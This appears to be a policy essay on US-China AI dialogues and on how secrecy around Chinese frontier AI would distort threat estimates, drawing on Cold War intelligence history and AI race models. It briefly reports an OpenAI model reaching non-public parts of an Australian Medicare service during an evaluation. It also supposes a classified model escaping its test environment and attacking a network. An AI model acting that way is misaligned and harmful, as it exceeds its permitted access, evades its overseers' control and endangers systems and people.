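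The talks' most concrete result is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary commits nobody to a policy, and China Focus notes that its definitions have no formal route to the US government's standards body.

Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two former American officials who took part in the talks, describe them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says participants can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". Hass has found that several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. A government that judged the talks by any one meeting could easily underrate them.

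The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring leading scientists together to discuss technical risk. The Safe AI Forum, a US-based organization, has convened five sessions since October 2023, in Britain, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on five red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Guest and Williams note that some company representatives signed too. The Shanghai session in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China attended. Scientists from rival countries have thus been able to agree on what would be dangerous, but their statements don't bind any laboratory.

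The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese ministries, local governments and think tanks took part, and the American side included the Asia Society. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists AI among several subjects, including political trust and trade, and gives no results. The meeting is good evidence that contact continued after the May reports of travel approval, but poor evidence about frontier laboratories, because the Chinese participants listed came from government and think tanks.

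### Whether the talks would survive

According to China Focus, unofficial talks on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua continued through the pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Official talks have been less durable. China canceled or suspended talks on military, climate and other matters after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

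China Focus argues that AI research contacts survived because both countries face the same technical risks, no established international body assesses those risks, and the researchers know one another personally. The essay also argues that cooperation intensified during the freeze. But Xiao, who helps run one of these channels, writes that chances for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly have become "increasingly limited". Both could be right, since think tanks can hold more meetings while fewer people from the laboratories attend.

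Talks between other specialists have stopped before. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first Pugwash conference, a 1957 meeting of scientists worried about nuclear weapons. China took part until 1960, then stayed away until 1985. Its absence began during its bomb program, but its split with the Soviet Union and its opposition to a nuclear test ban also help explain it. Unofficial nuclear talks between Americans and Chinese lapsed in 2019. According to Reuters, they resumed in Shanghai in March 2024, when Chinese participants said China would not need nuclear weapons to win a war over Taiwan.

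The AI talks survived past crises, which is encouraging, but those crises tested only whether the two sides were willing to meet. The Chinese participants were still free to discuss most of their own work. Under a mobilized program, both governments might want the talks to continue, perhaps more than before, but forbid the best-informed people to attend.

### Who could attend, and what they would know

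Under Chinese secrecy law, cleared staff can travel abroad with permission, but officials would have little reason to let an engineer from a secret laboratory spend two days with American experts.

China isolated its first bomb designers, but in the 1990s researchers from its nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia on ways to protect and account for nuclear material. The program ended after a US congressional committee published accusations in 1999 that China had stolen nuclear weapons designs. The exchange showed that people in a secret program can meet their foreign counterparts if both governments agree on a narrow subject. But these meetings took place three decades after China's first nuclear test, when it no longer had to hide whether it could build a bomb. A country in the middle of a race would probably be much more cautious.

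Senior advisers are more likely to attend. China Focus notes that scientists at the International Dialogues also advise their governments, so some might know that a program existed and roughly what it was for. They could not legally reveal this, and a foreign listener might not be able to tell whether they were withholding information or had none. A government could also use a friendly academic to spread a false impression. Western participants already wonder whether some Chinese colleagues are expressing their own views, partly because China's main AI safety network includes institutes with direct government ties.

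If all frontier work were classified, foreigners could still learn from these meetings how China thought about treaties, accidents and military use, but most of the people they met would have only old or secondhand knowledge of the best models. If only a core of this work were secret, company researchers could still discuss their public work, travel controls permitting, but might not know that a stronger model existed. Researchers who didn't know could mislead foreigners more effectively than liars, because they would have no reason to seem evasive.

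### Official talks as a substitute

Governments can discuss secret programs without revealing them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms talks. Official talks on AI could therefore continue even if Chinese laboratories stopped communicating with outsiders. The first such talks between American and Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024, were not encouraging. Hass calls the preparation "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. Later that year the two countries agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

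Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again to hold talks on AI. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York on 20 September, where their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Chinese state radio called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next session was set for November, according to Xinhua's list of the summit's results.

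In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had held talks "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

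Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes no Chinese official confirming this.

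It is unclear whether the separate November session took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention a separate session. Officials may have held it privately, treated the leaders' meeting as a replacement, or postponed it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

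The incident channel has similar gaps. EconoTimes reports that the governments have not named the people who would run it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. The published terms do not make clear whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would require a warning.

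A secret program would make the channel more useful but harder to rely on. If a classified Chinese model escaped its test environment and attacked an American network, Washington might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But the message would also reveal that the model existed and what it could do, so Chinese officials would have reason to stay silent unless they expected Washington to trace the attack to China anyway. Foreign governments would therefore hear mainly about accidents they were likely to discover for themselves.

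Having a channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.

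## How secrecy changes threat estimates

If China classified its leading AI work, foreign governments would still need threat estimates, meaning judgments of what China can do now or will be able to do by a given date. Premise 4 of the going-dark argument starts from the claim that these estimates would become less certain. That is probably true, but wider uncertainty is only one of the problems that lost information can cause:

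- The range of plausible answers grows. An analyst who now thinks that China trails by 3 to 12 months might have to allow for anything from a two-year lag to a small lead.
- The central estimate moves away from the truth. An analyst who sees only old models might conclude that China has stalled, and one who hears only official boasts might conclude the opposite.
- Analysts discover changes later. If they can test a new Chinese model every few months, they will notice a sudden improvement within months. If they have to wait for a spy or a public demonstration, they might not notice for years.

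A very uncertain estimate can still be centered on the right answer. An estimate with a narrow range centered on the wrong answer is more dangerous, because readers get no warning that it might be wrong.

### What a chip count leaves open

Foreigners could probably still count many of China's AI chips and data centers. A report by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP gave the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers (Washington Times, 2025).

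A chip count puts an upper limit on the size of a program. At 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 H100-class chips could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in 90 days. An analyst who trusted the count could therefore rule out a run ten times as large.

The same analyst would know much less about how good the resulting model was, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. Suppose that a classified program improved its methods for two years at some steady rate within that range. Its gain from better methods would be

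gain = 2^(24 / months per halving)

That comes to about 3 times at the slow end, 8 times in the middle and 28 times at the fast end. Even with a perfect chip count, the analyst would be unsure by a factor of more than eight about what the program could do with its chips. Analysts could narrow this range by assuming that China was improving about as fast as American laboratories, but that might be wrong.

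Compute is already a poor guide to the gap between the two countries' models. By Luong's figures, Alibaba used about a thirtieth as much compute for its top model of 2025 as xAI used for Grok 4. Yet Mahmood (2026), in House committee testimony, cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Someone with only the compute figures would probably have guessed a much longer lag. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise separates the democracies' large lead in compute from the contest over model intelligence.

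Copying may explain part of the difference. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Distillation can give a laboratory abilities that it could not have developed with its own chips. It can also leave some evidence, because the American companies can search their records for suspicious customers. A secret Chinese program might therefore leave traces in the United States for as long as it needed American models, but not afterward.

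Chip counts are least useful for judging intent. A government can buy the same chips to pursue AGI or for ordinary uses of AI, so a better count would not settle the disagreement between Chan and the Jamestown Foundation over whether Beijing is aiming for AGI.

### When silence is evidence

Analysts can sometimes learn something when publications stop. The best-known example is from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and most Soviet nuclear physicists moved to war work. Flyorov joined the air force as an engineer but kept arguing for nuclear research.

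In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American physics journals and noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He found no response even to his own discovery. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells the story in The New York Review of Books, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

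Flyorov was right about the project, but the silence had begun because physicists in several countries had worried since 1939 about what others might do with their results. Weart, a historian of physics, found that their self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt in the spring of 1939. The United States still had no large bomb program at that point. An analyst who noticed the silence immediately might have inferred a weapons project when there was still mostly worry among scientists.

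The missing papers were a good reason to investigate, but they gave no clue to the design of a bomb or how close the Americans were to building one, and the Soviet government needed spies to learn much more. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter. By then Soviet intelligence had obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and Peierls doubts that the letter would have been enough without it.

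A simple calculation shows when this kind of inference works. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory has made a breakthrough and is hiding it. The laboratory then stops publishing on the subject. The analyst thinks that this silence would be 90 percent likely if there were a breakthrough and 30 percent likely if there were not, since people also stop publishing because they change jobs, lose interest or want to protect a product. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of a breakthrough is now

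(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 percent

Now suppose that the state has classified the whole field. Laboratories are silent whatever they have found, so silence is 80 percent likely even without a breakthrough:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22 percent

The analyst has learned almost nothing. The same numbers also give the chance of a breakthrough if the laboratory goes on publishing normally:

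| Situation | Chance of a breakthrough after silence | Chance after normal publication |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories usually publish | 43% | 3% |
| The whole field is classified | 22% | 11% |

When laboratories usually publish, the analyst has a 58 percent chance of seeing normal publication, which would allow them to dismiss the danger almost entirely (right-hand column). Under full classification, that chance falls to 18 percent. Total secrecy therefore makes it harder both to raise a justified alarm and to rule out the danger.

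If only a core of the program were secret, the companies might publish as usual whether or not the secret team had succeeded. If the chance that they stopped publishing were 30 percent in both cases, an analyst who began with a 20 percent estimate that the team had succeeded would stay at 20 percent whether or not the companies published.

An analyst can learn more from a silence by looking at who stopped publishing and when. If 40 specialists in one training method stopped while their colleagues continued, the analyst would have good reason to suspect work on that method. A halt at every laboratory in the same month would probably mean that someone had given an order, but it would not show what anyone had found. As more Chinese companies keep their methods private to protect their profits, the 30 percent figure should rise and silence will become weaker evidence, even if China never classifies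 anything.

### The missile gap

The Soviet missile program shows how badly a government can misjudge a secret effort. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap.

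The American agencies had little to go on. The Soviet government barred foreigners from most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile program. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified CIA material, include a comparison of the estimate that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union really had:

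| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had based it partly on what Soviet factories could produce, using the output of one plant for the low figure and two plants for the high one. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, which was cumbersome and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. An analyst could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that China would put all the chips it owns into one program.

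Soviet leaders also took advantage of the lack of information. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Bird and Bird observe that the most exaggerated estimates came from the U.S. Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large threat.

By the spring of 1960, the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about what the absence of evidence meant. A working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large program could need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been hard to miss. The Air Force argued that the United States was failing to find the evidence.

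The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the joint estimate of August 1960, could not settle how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The Army and Navy preferred a projection of 200, the director of the CIA 400, and the Air Force 700. The agencies had not identified any troops training with ICBMs or any operational launch site. In a footnote, the head of Army intelligence objected that his colleagues were rejecting negative evidence as insufficient, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

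He was right, although his own preferred figure was more than twice the true one. The three projections differed by as much as 500 launchers, and the true number was still outside their range. A wide range is therefore not reliable protection against secrecy. All three groups assumed that the Soviet Union was building a substantial ICBM force, so they were all wrong in the same direction.

Better observation corrected the estimates of Soviet missiles. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 American U-2 spy plane flights had. Over the next year, satellite images showed that many suspected sites had no missiles. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing.

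A memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian records that U.S. intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet long-range missile launchers for mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125. In September, CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the joint estimate to between 10 and 25. That was still too high, but the new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125, included the true figure of 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

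The agencies had been much closer on the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles, most of which were within range of NATO targets in Europe. The new photographs left that estimate almost unchanged, at 250 to 300 launchers. American radar and other equipment had tracked tests of these missiles for years, so analysts relied less on assumptions.

Satellites would help less with AI than they did with Soviet missiles. In 1961 analysts wanted to count launchers, and they knew what to look for because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range. A data center that trains a secret model might look just like one that runs a shopping website.

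### Two bombs that came early

Secrecy can make a rival seem less advanced than it is. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

Peierls writes that in 1945 many Western soldiers and politicians thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb, but that many scientists rightly expected it to take less time. They had met Soviet physicists before Stalin's government made such contact nearly impossible in 1937. Personal contact can thus improve an estimate made years later, even if nobody revealed a secret, because it shows how good the other side's people are. Western scientists could not have learned from it about the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, who gave the Soviet team a detailed description of the American design.

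The American agencies also expected China's first bomb later than it came. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a draft estimate from December 1962 in which analysts thought a test was possible in 1963 but more likely some years later. The Air Force, which had been badly wrong about Soviet missiles, disagreed and correctly predicted 1963 or 1964. An agency's record on one secret program may therefore be a poor guide to its judgment of another.

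By July 1963, new photographs had convinced US intelligence agencies that China began a more ambitious weapons program in the late 1950s than they had thought likely, according to the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). The agencies had taken about five years to recognize the program's scale.

Photographs from 6 to 9 August 1964 showed a 325-foot tower near Lop Nur, surrounded by bunkers and instrument sites. In CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, the agencies correctly identified it as a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months, but wrongly did not expect China to have a bomb to test there by then.

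The agencies based their estimate on plutonium, which is made in reactors. The only suitable Chinese reactor they had found was a small one at Baotou. They believed it had started no earlier than late 1963 and that China would then need at least 18 months to prepare a bomb. Unless China had another source of material, it could not have a bomb ready before mid-1965. The agencies recognized that it would be odd to finish a test site so far ahead of the bomb. They explained the gap by noting that Chinese programs often progressed unevenly and that Lop Nur was very remote. On balance, they expected no test before 1965.

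China tested its bomb on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate. The bomb used uranium-235 that China had enriched at Lanzhou, and it contained no plutonium. The agencies knew about the plant but thought it was incomplete and behind schedule. Burr notes that Washington had expected China to follow earlier nuclear powers by testing a plutonium bomb first. Analysts of Chinese AI could make a similar mistake if they looked only for the huge training runs that American companies favor and missed a cheaper way to reach the same result.

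The agencies did warn that they were not very confident and that a test in 1964 was possible. Some officials took that possibility more seriously than the main conclusion. The Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat in September that China could test at almost any time, and on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that an explosion might come soon. An estimate whose main forecast is wrong can still be useful if analysts state their doubts and readers pay attention to them.

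Even after the test, the agencies acknowledged "serious gaps" in their information in the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (February 1965). They still thought China had probably used a second process to finish enriching the uranium from Lanzhou, and they could not entirely rule out a foreign source.

### The surprise at DeepSeek R1

Work that is mostly public can also surprise outsiders. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Luong writes that it "surprised the world". On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company, as investors worried that AI developers would need fewer of its chips.

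Attentive readers had plenty of warning about R1. DeepSeek had described R1's main training method in February 2024 and offered a preview of its reasoning model that November. In December it published V3, the model R1 was built on, along with the low cost figure that alarmed investors a month later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was the real innovation and that its cost roughly fit the existing trend of falling prices.

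Many well-informed people misjudged the gap between American and Chinese AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. DeepSeek's R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public.

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January could have read DeepSeek's cost figures in December. More disclosure would not have helped those who ignored the figures, which seriously weakens the claim that bad estimates come mainly from secrecy.

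Openness made the surprise much shorter. Anyone with enough computing power could test R1 on the day it came out, and by 28 January engineers at the website Hugging Face had started a public project to reproduce its training. The missile gap, by comparison, lasted about four years. Outsiders took much longer to agree on what DeepSeek had not published, and they were still disputing its chip numbers 18 months later.

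If R1 had been a classified project, there would have been no panic in January 2025. Western analysts would have kept overestimating the American lead until other evidence proved them wrong, and by then the Chinese model might have been much better.

### What intelligence agencies can see

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit spies and break into computers, so they do not have to rely on what Chinese companies publish. Secrecy might therefore damage their estimates much less than those of scholars. This is a good objection to premise 4, which is about government planners, who can read classified reports. The missile gap also supports the objection, since a secret satellite program and a spy did most to correct the estimate.

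Stealing a model's weights could recover some of the information lost to classification. The weights are a file, so American testers could examine a stolen copy as thoroughly as a published one. But they would have only one version, and they would need another stolen version to find out how fast the program was improving.

There is little public evidence of how well US agencies can track Chinese AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the agencies' annual public assessment, in which they call China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. That ranking doesn't show how much they know about any Chinese laboratory. The agencies have not said publicly whether they expected R1.

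The U.S. government has made intelligence on foreign AI a priority. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for officials to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It assigns the work to the intelligence agencies together with the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff, presumably because the agencies need technical help. In May 2025 the CIA also released videos in Mandarin to recruit Chinese officials as sources.

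Other developments that year suggested the opposite. *The Washington Post* reported in May that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 positions at the CIA over several years. In August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent. Neither plan shows that fewer people now work on Chinese AI, because managers could have protected those jobs or moved other staff into them.

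The CIA also may not have a spy with access to the program. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned at least 18 of the agency's sources between 2010 and 2012. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in 2023 that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network. A classified AI project with a few hundred vetted staff would be particularly hard to infiltrate.

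Intelligence agencies would lose information to Chinese secrecy even if their spies were excellent, because they also use public sources. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag by running DeepSeek's published weights on rented chips. If China stopped releasing models, the government and everyone else would lose that test. The government would also have fewer ways to check what its secret sources claimed.

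Iraq shows why those checks matter. United Nations weapons inspectors left the country in December 1998. In October 2002 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion the US-led search team found no stockpiles of either. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. With the inspectors gone, the agencies had far less independent evidence to test his story against.

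Legislators face a different difficulty, because an agency may have good evidence that it cannot show them. In January 1960 CIA director Allen Dulles told a Senate hearing that the Soviet Union was not running a crash ICBM program. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, asked why the agencies had changed their "yardstick" for measuring the threat. When another senator asked about failed Soviet launches, Dulles replied that the subject was sensitive because of the sources. Many of the senators did not believe him. He was right that there was no crash program, although his figures were still far too high.

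Today, a senator who doubts CAISI's claims about a Chinese model can ask a university to repeat the tests. If the Chinese program were classified, the senator could read a secret report but could not check it independently. American allies would depend on what Washington chose to share, and most scholars would depend on leaks and official statements.

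## How uncertainty leads to worst-case planning

According to Premise 4 of the going-dark argument, American planners who knew less about China's program would prepare for the most dangerous version they could not rule out. They would have reasons to do so, but they could also plan for the most likely case or wait for better evidence. Secrecy can also lead a government to do too little, and formal models give conflicting results on whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer.

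### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, which John Herz described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". They gather power too, and no state ends up safer, even if none of them wanted a war.

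Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain's navy, which protected merchant ships but could also raid any country's coast and cut off that country's colonies. Leaders often fail to see how threatening their own side looks. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. An official who believes this will take a rival's alarm as proof that the rival has bad intentions.

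Jervis argues that a state that could survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement can wait for clear evidence, while a more vulnerable one has to react to ambiguous signs. Americans disagreed about their own vulnerability when they debated a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, but supporters thought that would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

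Vulnerability makes a large difference in the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman invented for an AI race. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and restraint is the better choice if the chance *p* that the rival also holds back exceeds 1/9. Suppose that being left behind is a disaster worth −10 and the other payoffs stay the same. Restraint is then better only if

10p − 10(1 − p) > 2p + (1 − p)

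which means that *p* must exceed 11/19, or about 58 percent. A government that thinks it could never recover from losing the race needs far more confidence in China, and secrecy makes that confidence harder to gain.

### How a wider range changes the plan

Suppose analysts estimate that China trails the United States by 8 months and consider anything from 6 to 10 plausible. A cautious planner assumes 6. China then classifies its frontier work, and the plausible range widens to 0 to 16 months. The central estimate is still 8, but the same planner now assumes that the United States has no lead, even if China's program has not improved.

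Always assuming the shortest plausible lag is a crude rule. A more careful planner would weigh the cost of preparing too little against the cost of preparing too much. Suppose that each month by which the plan underestimates China costs *a* times as much as each month by which it overestimates China. Expected losses are lowest when the chance that China is closer than the plan assumes is 1/(1 + a). If every lag in the range is equally likely, the planner should therefore assume

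planning lag = shortest lag + (longest lag − shortest lag) / (1 + a)

| Cost of underestimating China, compared with overestimating it | Planning lag if the range is 6–10 months | Planning lag if the range is 0–16 months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 times as high | 7 months | 4 months |
| 9 times as high | 6.4 months | 1.6 months |

A wider range of estimates therefore leads planners to prepare for a greater threat only if they think underestimating China is worse than overestimating it. Defense planners usually do, and Jervis gives a reason to expect them to exaggerate how much worse it is. Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma think that money is the only cost of building up arms. They overlook the chance that a rival will respond, and in an AI race they might also overlook the chance of an accident with a rushed system.

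Worst-case planning could greatly shorten safety testing. Suppose an American laboratory wants five months to test a dangerous new model before release. A planner who assumes a lead of 6.4 months can agree and still expect to stay ahead. One who assumes 1.6 months might allow about six weeks. If China in fact trails by 8 months, the United States has taken a greater risk than staying ahead required.

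Spending would rise for similar reasons. Under the narrower range, a government that wants a six-month lead has one even in the worst case. Under the wider range, it would have to gain another six months to be sure of that lead, and the contracts and priority ratings that the USCC proposed would be an obvious way to try. American companies already outspend Chinese ones by a wide margin, so the government would be spending much of the new money because it didn't know how far behind China was.

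Washington would also have more reason to hide its own work, since a rival that was nearly level could pull ahead by stealing one good idea. Chinese analysts would then face the same uncertainty about American progress. A cautious Chinese planner would plan for the longest plausible Chinese lag, which is 10 months when both countries are fairly open and 16 when both are secretive. The gap between the American and Chinese worst cases would thus grow from 4 months to 16. Washington would see its crash program as an attempt to avoid falling behind, while Beijing might see it as an attempt to make a lead of more than a year permanent.

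The Manhattan Project is good evidence that fear of an unseen rival can drive a program forward. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. Scientists found this very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to support uranium research, said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail.

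Better information did not stop the project, however. The paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. A crash program acquires staff, budgets and new purposes, so a government might not cancel one even if it later learned that China had been far behind.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which sharing information can make a race more dangerous, even though one would expect it to reduce any danger caused by ignorance.

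The players are teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly draws a capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

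A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

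| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, the teams know nothing, so neither can tell whether it is ahead. A team that cuts precautions would add at least as much risk as it gains in expected benefit from winning, so both take full precautions.

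A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/2. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak one takes more risk. Since the more capable team always wins in this equilibrium, a serious risk of disaster arises only when both teams are weak.

When both capabilities are public, the risk depends on the size of the lead. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it drops all its precautions. If the stronger team leads by 0.3, it has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take full precautions. The two capabilities have a three in four chance of being within 1 of each other but only a one in four chance of both falling in the lower half of the range, so public knowledge makes dangerous races more common.

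With less enmity between teams, the order can change, as the last row shows. A team that would benefit from a rival's success has a reason to keep some precautions even when it is behind, so the leader can keep more of its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others. They also warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

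Nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for two countries, so the percentages are not forecasts. They are useful because they show that a team can respond to good information by taking more risk. A test showing that a Chinese model was three months behind might alarm Washington more than no test.

### When shared information makes a race safer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but allow for luck, and they apply it to two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, then

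chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and about 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10.

In this version, states that share information about their capabilities and discover a large gap compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of catching up and the stronger one can be careful with little risk of losing its lead. If they discover they are close, they cut their precautions sharply. Sharing lowers the overall risk if the calming effect is larger, which it is when a small advantage does not decide who wins.

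Shared information raises the risk when *m* and enmity are both high. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, it starts to raise the risk when *m* is about 6. At that level, a state that leads by a third of the range wins about 95 percent of the time.

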